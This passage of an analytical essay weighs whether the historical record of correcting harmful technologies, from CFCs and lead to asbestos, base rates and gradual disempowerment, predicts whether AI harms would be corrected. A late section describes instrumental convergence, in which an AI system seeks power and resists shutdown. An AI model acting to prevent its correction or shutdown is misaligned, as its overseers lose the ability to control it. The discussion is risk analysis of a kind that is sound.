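Some cases in the agency's volumes support Huang. Alarm over swine flu led to vaccinations that hurt people, and chemists did solve the CFC problem by inventing other gases. But DuPont had put that research aside until regulation looked likely. Chisso also offered an engineering solution, a waste water treatment plant that it opened with great ceremony in December 1959, but the plant did not remove the mercury. Engineers at both companies could have done better, but their employers had little reason to ask them to.

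The comparison has important limits. Neither volume includes a case about software. Most of the cases involve something that people breathed, swallowed or released into the environment, and scientists could settle the argument by measuring how much of it was there. The loss of human influence that worries some AI researchers has no comparable unit of measurement. The two volumes also cannot supply a failure rate for either chemicals or AI.

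Maynard gives his own view in *Jensen Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's CEO reveals a very human vulnerability* (2026), which he wrote on the day Huang stepped down in November. He argues that an engineering approach can't easily resolve risks that come from how people behave. He is particularly concerned with "orphan risks", which companies overlook because they define risk too narrowly. Damage to the ozone layer was once an orphan risk, because refrigerator companies in 1950 had no reason to employ anyone who studied the stratosphere.

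## What a base rate drawn from this record can show

Unlike the European Environment Agency's hand-picked cases, a simple count of technologies seems to give a failure rate. Inventors and firms have released hundreds of important technologies that nobody could steer, and none ended civilisation, so AI probably won't either.

### The argument at its best

Someone can make this argument carefully without claiming that technology is safe. Cars have killed tens of millions of people, but societies survived the car and can still change their streets.

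The argument also doesn't depend on a theory of how AI works. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people forecast better from how similar cases turned out than from the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock found that unusually accurate forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Details can mislead because almost every important technology looks exceptional to people when it arrives.

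Versions of the argument are easy to find in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) cites history as evidence that technology makes lives better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supply one premise, that AI belongs in the same group as earlier technologies. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) summarises their view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet.

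Others count failed warnings instead of technologies. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in 2023, writing for the venture capital firm a16z that every new technology that matters, including the car, had set off a moral panic.

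The car is a poor example for Andreessen, because people who wrongly predict the end of civilisation can still be right to expect serious harm. Americans who worried about the car in 1923 were wrong if they expected society to collapse, but right that it would kill an enormous number of people. The prime minister was wrong too, yet the next war killed perhaps 70 million people, even though armies hardly used the gas that people had feared.

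### Events that killed 1 percent of humanity

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who works on AI at Berkeley, estimated how often events kill a large share of humanity. He combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. He found that 11 events since 1500 had each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, a base rate of about 2 percent a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. He counted China's Taiping Rebellion twice, as a war and as a famine, but removing the duplicate hardly changes the rate.

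Events that killed ten times as many people happened about a tenth as often, so the chance of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity is about 0.2 percent a year, or 5 percent over the next 25 years.

Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were all much smaller. He concluded that no technology had caused a catastrophe by his definition, and that a new technology is therefore little reason in itself to expect one. He still expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to that 5 percent, because it can copy itself, as epidemics do, and coordinate, as armies do.

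Steinhardt's finding about technology depends on his threshold, which requires an event to kill 1 percent of humanity within ten years. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 80 million deaths. Motor traffic kills 1.67 million people a year, or about 0.2 percent of humanity per decade. The two highest estimates for air pollution from fossil fuels are 5.1 million and 8.7 million deaths a year, or about 0.6 and 1.1 percent per decade. If the highest estimate is right, fossil fuels meet the threshold every decade at the present rate, but a list of wars and famines does not include pollution.

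That highest estimate is probably too high. Also, most victims of air pollution are old, so counting lost years of life would put pollution further below a famine. Still, the claim that "no technology has ever done this" is much weaker than it sounds if it depends on which curve researchers use to relate smoke to deaths.

Technology also contributed to some of the catastrophes that Steinhardt did count. Ships carried smallpox to the Americas, for example, and factories armed both sides in the world wars. Steinhardt stresses that most of the catastrophes had several causes. If drift ever did harm on this scale, it might well do so by making a war or a famine worse, and a list like his would include only the war or the famine.

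### Zero disasters in how many cases?

Suppose we set these problems aside and accept that no technology has ended civilisation. How low does that make the risk from the next one? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for questions like this:

chance of disaster in the next case = (disasters so far + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2)

The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate of disaster from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With no cases, it gives an estimate of one half. Each safe case lowers the estimate, but never to zero.

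A second method asks how high the true rate could be without making the clean record a surprise. If each technology had a 9.5 percent chance of causing disaster, 30 in a row would all turn out safe about 5 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 9.5 percent the 95 percent upper bound for 30 cases. Both numbers fall as the number of cases grows:

| Cases without a disaster | Laplace's estimate for the next case | 95 percent upper bound |
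|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12, or 8.3% | 26% |
| 30 | 1 in 32, or 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002, or 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,002, or 0.001% | 0.003% |

With 30 cases, it is fair to conclude that AI probably won't end civilisation, but this is little comfort, because a 1 in 32 chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected toll of 250 million. Dividing the same history into 1,000 cases would make the argument far more reassuring without adding any evidence.

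Historians have studied a few dozen technologies in depth. The agency's two volumes contain 34 case studies, which would put the estimate at 1 in 36. Counting each of the 100,000 chemicals in commercial use would lower the estimate, but most of those chemicals could never have ended civilisation, so their safety is weak evidence about a technology that might. Adding harmless inventions such as the stapler would lower it further without providing any evidence about AI.

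One remedy is to count only inventions that looked dangerous when they were new. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this for human extinction in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, using a version of Laplace's rule that starts with more weight on very low and very high rates. The estimated chance of extinction from the next invention was 0.61 percent when he counted inventions individually and 6.33 percent when he grouped them into categories. These estimates imply about 81 inventions in about seven categories. They differ by a factor of ten, although the history and the formula are the same. He also calculated that, with categories, the rate would have to be above 48.7 percent for a record with no extinctions to be less than 1 percent likely, so the record rules out very little.

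Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, like coin tosses, but the outcomes of different technologies are linked. Cars created the market for leaded petrol, for example. The same few governments and scientific institutions did much of the correcting, so if they had been weaker, several technologies would have turned out worse together. If 30 technologies provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, the estimate rises from 3.1 to 8.3 percent and the upper bound from 9.5 to 26 percent.

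Some of the cases, notably nuclear weapons and fossil energy, are also unfinished, so it is too early to count them as safe.

It is unclear whether risk should be counted per invention. Steinhardt counts by year, but he mentions that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, there should be far more of them per decade now. His data include fewer catastrophes since about 1960, but nobody has properly tested whether catastrophes keep pace with growth.

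### Which group AI belongs to

The count of past technologies also takes for granted that a technology is what AI most resembles. Freitas-Groff compared several other reference classes. He was interested in superhuman AI, which would outperform people at nearly everything, and in whether it would cause human extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | What counts as the bad outcome | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
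|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | An existing species dies out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Humans die out | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far | An incident kills everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Humans die out | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

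Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. He had to choose how much weight to give each class, and he describes the whole exercise as rough.

The species comparison gives the most worrying numbers, and past extinctions are a reason to take it seriously. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the large mammals of the Americas and Australia died out. A review by the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky concluded that humans set off many of these extinctions, though climate change affected when and where they happened. Losses were mildest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people and developed defences.

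But humans are unusual predators. Most predators begin to starve when their prey becomes scarce, so they don't wipe it out. Humans could switch to other food and keep hunting the last mammoths whenever they met them. Freitas-Groff adjusted some of his estimates downward because people are an exceptional species. The ordinary average of his estimates is 6.7 percent, but the geometric average, which is less sensitive to a few high values, is 0.5 percent.

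Critics call such comparisons "reference class tennis" because each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. They are partly right, since people will choose the class that fits how they already think of AI, whether that is inventions because they see it as a tool or species because they see it as a rival. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate of the risk. For instance, someone who believes the risk is below 1 in 1,000 has to give the species class almost no weight, and should be able to say why.

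He also estimated what share of the resources now available to people would come under AI control. His range was 5 to 60 percent, with averages between about 16 and 26 percent, far above his figures for extinction. This estimate is closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment, which does not require anyone to die. However, he based it on figures such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments spend. An AI system that managed half the economy on people's instructions would count towards the total, so the estimate is not the chance that people lose control.

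The choice of reference class also affects how quickly we should expect trouble. Empires usually took decades or centuries to fall, and mass extinctions generally lasted many thousands of years. Those examples suggest that people would have time to notice a decline and respond. But we can't tell from fossils whether a species vanished in one year or a thousand, and Roman armies had nothing like nuclear weapons, which can destroy a city in seconds.

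### Harm to the people living through it

A technology can make life worse for generations without destroying civilisation. A 2026 essay accepts that AI is a normal technology but argues that history is still not reassuring. It argues that the two largest technological changes in history, agriculture and industrialisation, harmed most of the people who lived through them. Early farmers ate a poorer diet than hunter-gatherers and caught more diseases. Factory towns exposed their inhabitants to smoke, infection and dangerous work. Later generations benefited, but the essay estimates that the harmful period lasted about 10,000 years for agriculture and about a century for industry.

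The essay makes similar but weaker cases against writing, iron, and electricity combined with computing. ChatGPT supplied the list and much of the argument in response to a question that was, by the essay's own account, leading. The essay treats vaccines and sanitation as exceptions that did good almost immediately. It suggests that technologies that change production or coordination tend to help the powerful first.

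Several readers objected in the comments:

- One pointed out that by the year 1000 there were probably more well-off people than there had been people of any kind before farming. The reply was that this is little comfort to those who get the bad years.
- Another thought farming must have been worth it because fewer children starved. He gave up the point after others cited evidence that farmers were worse fed and lost part of their crop to tax.
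- A third noted that big cities had been deadly since Roman times and that child labour was normal long before factories, so industry may have continued these harms rather than created them.
- A fourth compared AI to oil, which has ruined weakly governed countries but made Norway rich, and suggested that modern institutions might handle a new technology better.

The third objection is the strongest. In 1841 a baby born in Liverpool could expect to live about 26 years, compared with about 41 in England and Wales as a whole. But most people did not live in towns like Liverpool, and national life expectancy hardly changed between the 1820s and the 1860s. Without coal, a population that doubled between 1801 and 1851 might well have been hungrier. Industry clearly harmed many Britons alive at the time, but the claim that it harmed most of them goes too far. The evidence that farming harmed early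 farmers is better, because their skeletons are shorter and have worse teeth, but it is much less certain that the damage lasted 10,000 years.

The essay is a good answer to Schlott's claim that technology improves lives, since people can wait a very long time for the improvement. It is a weaker answer to the claim that AI probably won't end civilisation, because neither agriculture nor industry ended it. The essay describes costly misdirection, sometimes on a scale that would count as catastrophe. Two cases are also a tiny sample, as the essay concedes.

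### Survivorship

No species can record its own extinction, so a historical record without one doesn't show that technology is safe. If each new technology had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on a planet, about 42 out of a thousand planets would still have inhabitants after 30 technologies. Historians on all 42 would find no extinctions in their records, even though every one of those technologies had carried a 10 percent risk.

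Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose threshold for catastrophe appears throughout this record, argued in a 2010 paper with Anders Sandberg that this problem casts an "anthropic shadow" over the past. People will tend to underestimate the dangers that would have left nobody to study them, so estimates of those dangers based on history need correcting upward.

In 2024 the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that there is no such bias, and that people may use their own survival as evidence in the ordinary way. People in a dangerous world would probably have died by now, so finding ourselves alive makes it more likely that we live in a safe one. An older thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie supports his view. A man who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

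Whether survival counts as evidence can change the estimated risk a great deal. Suppose every technology carries the same risk of extinction, which is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Humanity would survive 30 technologies 97 percent of the time at the lower risk, but only 4 percent of the time at the higher one. If survival counts as evidence, the chance that the higher risk is correct falls from 50 to about 4 percent, and the risk from the next technology is about 0.5 percent. If it doesn't, the risk from the next technology is still about 5 percent.

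Thomas is probably right that survival is some evidence of safety. But survivorship bias matters less than either side's calculations suggest, because most disasters leave survivors who can record them, and Steinhardt found no case of a technology killing a tenth of humanity. If technologies had often come close to killing everyone, people should have lived through many partial disasters. This reasoning fails only for a danger that could kill everyone with little visible harm beforehand.

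The evidence about natural dangers is also better than the evidence about technological ones. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2019 that, since our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They tested for survivorship bias and found it unlikely to change the result much. No such calculation is possible for nuclear weapons, which have existed for only 81 years, let alone for advanced AI.

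### Rare, very large losses

A short record can also mislead people about losses that leave survivors. Steinhardt's figures imply that in 1,000 years there would be about 20 events that each killed 1 percent of humanity and two that each killed 10 percent. Each group would kill the equivalent of 20 percent of the world's population. But there is about a two in three chance that any given 200 years would include none of the larger events, and an average taken over such a period would miss half the expected deaths.

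When insurers price earthquakes or terrorism, they treat total losses as the number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. To estimate that average, they need some idea of how bad an event can be. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has a good list of the disasters advanced AI could cause, so assigning probabilities to them is premature. It calls the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones "the Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet.

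Their mathematical model sorts disasters into those that have happened, those someone has imagined and those nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on the first group leaves out the other two. They propose that one team should write detailed scenarios and that insurance specialists should separately estimate how likely and costly each would be. Repeating this would gradually move disasters out of the third group.

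The US federal terrorism insurance programme has already asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never happened. The scenario, written for a 2024 survey, was a car bomb packed with radioactive caesium in central Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind speed.

Steinhardt is wary of using stories as forecasts because most are too specific to be probable. Vivid detail can make an AI disaster seem more likely, even though each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely. Carpenter and colleagues hope that separating the writers from the insurers will limit this effect, and they think spelling out a far-fetched scenario could also calm people who fear it too much. Both hopes are reasonable, but the method works best when parts of the scenario are familiar. An insurer pricing the Atlanta bomb can draw on real explosions and the known value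 of the buildings, but one pricing a gradual loss of human influence would have no past claims to consult.

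## Arguments over whether AI would remain correctable

Insurers have no past claims they could use to price the risk of a gradual loss of human influence. People who disagree about this risk argue instead about which conditions let societies correct earlier technologies, and whether AI would remove those conditions.

Past corrections needed someone who could see the harm and someone with leverage over those causing it. Clair Patterson could measure lead, and Dutch parents could see the traffic on their own streets. People have had leverage as consumers, voters, workers and soldiers. Americans bought fewer spray cans when they heard about damage to the ozone layer. The Dutch could vote out a government that ignored their children's deaths. In 1902, more than 100,000 Pennsylvania coal miners stopped work for five months. With winter coming, President Theodore Roosevelt pressed the mine owners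 to accept arbitration, and the miners won higher pay and shorter hours. In 1917, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison refused to keep shooting at demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within days.

Some people used their leverage for others, as parents and doctors did for children with lead in their blood. Few people did so for whales and farmed chickens, and correction came very late or not at all.

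### Leverage from being needed

AI could remove this leverage without anyone planning it, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They have in mind a slow change made up of ordinary improvements in AI, with no sudden takeover by machines. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
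2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because no economy or government has been able to run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward harm to people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than human employees do.
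5. Trouble in one part of society spreads to others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can buy political influence and use it to obtain rules that make them richer.
6. If the economy, the state and culture all stop serving people at once, humans could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Most of this depends on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to keep people healthy and educated. It needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. A company needs workers who can strike and customers who can boycott it. If AI systems earned most of the income and did most of the work, including policing, rulers would lose much less by ignoring citizens, even if citizens kept all their current legal rights.

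Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. The comparison therefore suggests that AI income would be most dangerous where citizens' rights are already weak. However, a state with advanced AI might not need people to serve as police, as even oil states do.

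People who are needed can still be treated badly. American planters needed enslaved people, and the Uzbek government needed cotton pickers, but neither group could safely refuse to work. Decent treatment also does not always depend on being needed, since retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions, largely because they vote. Mutual need probably helped people win rights such as the vote, and laws and habits can protect those rights after the need has weakened. Nobody knows how long that protection would last, because no government has ever managed without most of its people.

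### Slow build-up and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event on a huge scale, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

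Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might have coped with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up of problems to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much, and to nuclear stockpiles, where each new weapon slightly raises the danger.

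Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger and could happen while the economy is growing. That could make it harder to correct than the repeated crises Kasirzadeh describes, which would at least warn people that something was wrong.

The outbreak of war in 1914 supports Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. European governments had spent decades building up alliances, armies and mobilisation plans, and an assassination set off a war far larger than the quarrel behind it. The 1965 blackout that Winner wrote about counts against the hypothesis, because it shows that people can repair the damage even after a very large cascade. A single relay at a Canadian power station was set too low and disconnected a line that was carrying a safe load. The remaining lines became overloaded, and the failure spread until about 30 million people had no electricity. Engineers restored the power within about 13 hours, and the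 electricity companies later set up a council to make the network more reliable. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, but she does not try to say how much damage would make recovery impossible.

### The comparison with colonialism

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) thinks that earlier waves of automation may be the wrong guide to AI. He explores a worst case, which he does not present as the likely outcome, and argues that its closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

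Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families and suppressed religious and political institutions. Young people lost the adults who would have taught them how to live. Many communities could no longer sustain their old ways, and addiction and other social problems made it hard for their members to join the new economy.

Carvalho fears that AI could start a similar loss of ability. In 2023 Google DeepMind's coding program went from matching the median contestant in programming competitions to beating 85 percent of contestants. Students who hear this have less reason to learn to code. If many give up, the same program will beat perhaps 95 percent of the next generation without improving. Other losses follow, because people who skip the simple parts of a job never develop the judgement for the difficult parts, and children learn less when fewer people around them are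 skilled. This matters for correction because people who have forgotten how to do a job can't easily take it back from a machine.

The comparison is weak on cause because colonization was mostly not drift. Colonists took land deliberately, and the diseases they brought killed enormous numbers of people. The comparison fits better with the claim about being needed. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whose work Carvalho cites, argued that settlers who wanted land rather than labour set out to eliminate the people living on it. Some societies partly recovered. New Zealand counted about 42,000 Māori in 1896 and nearly 900,000 in 2023, although a much smaller share of them now speak the language.

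Carvalho also reports a case that counts against the collapse in skill he fears. After a computer beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Lee retired, but other players studied the machine's moves and changed how they played. In 2023 one of them beat a leading program by exploiting a weakness.

His less extreme example, the samurai, is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Japan's rulers had depended on the samurai to fight. Once the government could arm conscripted peasants with rifles, it no longer needed the samurai, and in 1876 it ended their stipends. Some rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them. But many others became officials, teachers and army officers, because the new state needed educated people. The worry about AI is that people may have no new role to move into.

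### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards ruin with hardly any opposition. Their scenarios include only positive feedback, in which each problem makes the others worse. He thinks they leave out negative feedback, such as strikes, protests and new laws, which would slow or reverse the process. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic and cites Winner's 1977 book for the idea of technology developing on its own, though Winner rejected strict determinism.

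Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He admits that both had mostly short-lived effects. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, made machine-breaking a capital crime and hanged some of the workers, and the textile machines spread.

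The Swing Riots achieved more than Carvalho suggests. The authorities hanged 19 people and shipped about 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in 1969 that threshing machines did not return on their old scale. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, though most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. Carvalho agrees that such pressure mattered, arguing that the industrial revolution avoided catastrophe partly because frightened elites eventually accepted universal suffrage and the welfare state.

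People are already resisting AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to spoil the data on which companies train their models, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded limits on AI's use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than handloom weavers could. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect or stop its development.

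He is probably right that people would not lose their influence quietly. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would lose its force as AI replaced the workers who strike and the soldiers who disobey. If they are right, people have to resist while they still have leverage. The miners of 1902 could wait for winter to strengthen their strike, but workers would gain nothing by waiting once AI had replaced them.

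Competition between countries is another obstacle to correction. Jedlička expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths, as Denmark and the United States did with nitrogen, which would make a single worldwide failure less likely. Carvalho expects all three to end up prioritizing speed. Western governments fear falling behind China, and they need growth to pay for pensions and health care. European powers before 1914 also had different political systems, yet nearly all of them prepared for a fast war.

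Jedlička acknowledges that governments might crush a revolt and entrench themselves for decades. He also warns that societies' past success in escaping technological traps may reflect survivorship bias, and that nobody can be sure of the same luck with machines cleverer than people.

### Speed

If AI's harms grow faster than earlier ones did, a short delay could be worse than a long one used to be. When a harm doubles at a steady rate, its growth before correction is:

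growth = 2^(correction lag ÷ doubling time)

The numbers below are invented to show how this works, and do not estimate the harm from AI or any other technology:

| Illustration | Harm doubles every | Correction lag | Growth before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow harm, slow correction | 10 years | 30 years | 8-fold |
| Fast harm, quicker correction | 6 months | 3 years | 64-fold |
| Fast harm, very quick correction | 6 months | 18 months | 8-fold |

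In the second row, society responds ten times as quickly as in the first, but the harm still grows eight times as much. Society would have to respond twenty times as quickly to keep the growth in harm to that of the first row. By comparison, if CFC production had grown at 3 percent a year, as forecasters expected, it would have risen by less than half in the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol.

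The formula has limits. No harm doubles forever, and a tiny harm that grows 64-fold may still be small. The formula also uses a fixed lag, although people tend to react sooner when harm grows quickly and visibly.

The spread of Covid-19 in spring 2020 is a good test of the argument about speed, though a virus is not a technology. In several European countries infections were doubling roughly every three or four days, so a two-week delay could multiply them 16-fold. Countries whose governments hesitated briefly suffered badly, which supports the argument. But most of those governments shut down much of ordinary life within weeks, whereas Britain took a century to deal with asbestos.

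The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a case on the other side. Automated trading helped drive share indexes down by hundreds of points in a few minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices recovered much of the loss within half an hour. No official could have acted that fast, but people had installed the safeguard beforehand. A safeguard like this works for a danger people have foreseen and can measure, such as a falling price. It's much harder to build one for a loss of human influence.

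Narayanan and Kapoor, who put AI in the same group as electricity and the internet, doubt that AI's effects will arrive so fast. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. A laboratory may invent something in months, but firms and professions take decades to change how they work. An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

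In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan repeated their main point with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will take years unless somebody reforms them.

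Electricity supports their view. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. Leaded petrol is evidence against it. Drivers could put it in the cars they already had, and it made up roughly 90 percent of American petrol about 13 years after it went on sale. AI can spread both ways. A hospital has to reorganise itself to use AI well, but anyone with a phone can start asking a chatbot for advice today.

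*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that the survey left out companies that build AI into their own software. It also argues that slow adoption reflects institutions and does not make the technology ordinary. Its example of fast change is programming, where Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had by then written about 90 percent of its own code.

The habits and rules that delay a hospital's use of AI will also delay a regulator's response to it. If both take decades, there should be roughly as much time to correct mistakes as there was with cars. The danger is greatest when harm doesn't depend on slow institutions adopting AI, as when a criminal uses it to attack them, because then only the correction is delayed. This is a good reason for societies to follow Kapoor and colleagues' recommendation to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb shocks,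 which they consider the most neglected defence.

### Generality

Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could often move to work that machines could not do. Carvalho cites figures showing that in Britain, between 1700 and 1840, the share of men working in agriculture fell from 61 to 29 percent, while the share in industry rose from 19 to 47 percent. Many suffered in the move, but employers still needed them. Carvalho objects that earlier machines mostly took over physical work, at which humans are not especially good, and people then moved up to tasks that required more thought. If AI also does those tasks, there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder".

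An AI that works in every sector could also make it harder for institutions to correct one another. When carmakers sold unsafe cars, journalists exposed them, Congress passed a law and courts enforced it. If the companies, the newspapers, the legislators' staff and the courts all relied on the same few AI systems, a fault in those systems could mislead all of them at once.

Fossil energy supports this worry. Coal, oil and gas are far harder to replace than CFCs were because almost every part of the economy came to use them, while CFCs had a few specific uses. Britain's shift from farming to industry counts against the worry, since it affected nearly everyone and left most people richer and able to vote, although this took more than a century.

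AI's generality might also help people resist it. Handloom weavers were a small group, and the machines that replaced them gave everyone else cheaper cloth. If AI threatened lawyers, drivers and programmers within the same few years, they would have a common interest and many votes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control even when AI is far more capable, and to spend a growing part of their work supervising it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, suggests that this picture may be less reassuring than the name "normal technology" implies. If AI slowly becomes able to replace people in much of what they do, the result could be as strange as anything the pessimists expect, only later. *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess to question whether supervision would last. Teams of humans and computers used to beat computers playing alone,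 but since about 2013 the human has added nothing. Governing a country has no agreed score as chess does, so people may have useful things to add for longer, but they may also find it harder to tell when they no longer do.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi liken large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise relations between people in every sector. In their account, a chatbot's user is in effect dealing with the many people whose writing went into the model, though it feels like dealing with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi expect the future to be a mess, much as the past two centuries of industrial change have been, and think social scientists should study it as it happens instead of predicting a single great break.

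This is a useful corrective to stories in which an all-powerful machine sweeps human institutions away, but it is not a reason to expect a mild outcome. Bureaucracies pursuing grain quotas helped starve tens of millions of people in China, though the quotas had no will of their own. Expectations of AI can also do harm. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell argues that one dubious way of thinking about AI helped give rise to DOGE, the office that the Trump administration set up in 2025 to cut government spending. A government that dismisses its inspectors because it expects AI to replace them loses some of its ability to correct harm, whether or not the AI works.

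### Systems that act against correction

When earlier technologies went uncorrected, people were defending them. Oil companies, for example, funded the Global Climate Coalition. An advanced AI system might defend itself. Carvalho and Kasirzadeh both describe the usual argument for this, called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, power and continued operation, so a system that plans well may seek them, even if nobody asked it to and it has no ill will. If being switched off would keep the system from finishing its task, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

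Farrell and Shalizi reject this picture. Building on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), they call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may well be right about language models themselves, but companies now give these models goals and tools and let them work on their own for long periods. Such a system could obstruct its users while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, even if it had no real motives.

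The historical record has no close precedent for AI that resists correction, but computer worms come nearest. In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers. It turned off security updates, blocked the websites of antivirus companies and spread to millions of machines, although Microsoft had published a fix the month before. A group of companies and researchers largely cut the worm off from its makers by taking control of the web addresses they meant to use to send it orders, but infected machines were still turning up years later. Conficker shows that software can resist removal, though only in ways its makers had programmed.

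Because bacteria adapt without any programmer, farm antibiotics bred resistant strains. But China's ban on colistin in animal feed suggests that a harm that adapts can still be corrected. Once farmers stopped using the drug, resistant bacteria lost their advantage and became much rarer within about two years. Officials could remove the cause because bacteria do not learn of a ban in advance. An AI system that could read its developers' plans might prepare for the correction, which no earlier technology could do. Evidence from actual incidents with AI agents is therefore more useful here than any analogy.

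### Using AI to correct harm

AI could also make correction faster. Kulveit and colleagues, though pessimistic, suggest developing AI tools that would forecast the effects of decisions, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. Carvalho mentions a proposal to use AI systems under firm human direction to control dangerous ones, but adds Nick Bostrom's warning that this would fail if one system gained an unbeatable lead over the rest.

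The ozone layer supports the hopeful view, since a better system might have recognised the Antarctic hole in NASA's satellite data sooner and helped chemists find substitutes for CFCs. Asbestos is evidence against that view. A century passed between the first British warning and the ban, and faster research would have shortened the delay only a little, because for most of that time companies resisted and governments failed to act.

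Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Correction includes both kinds of task, such as measuring lead in a blood sample, which has a right answer, and persuading a legislature to ban a profitable fuel, which is open-ended.

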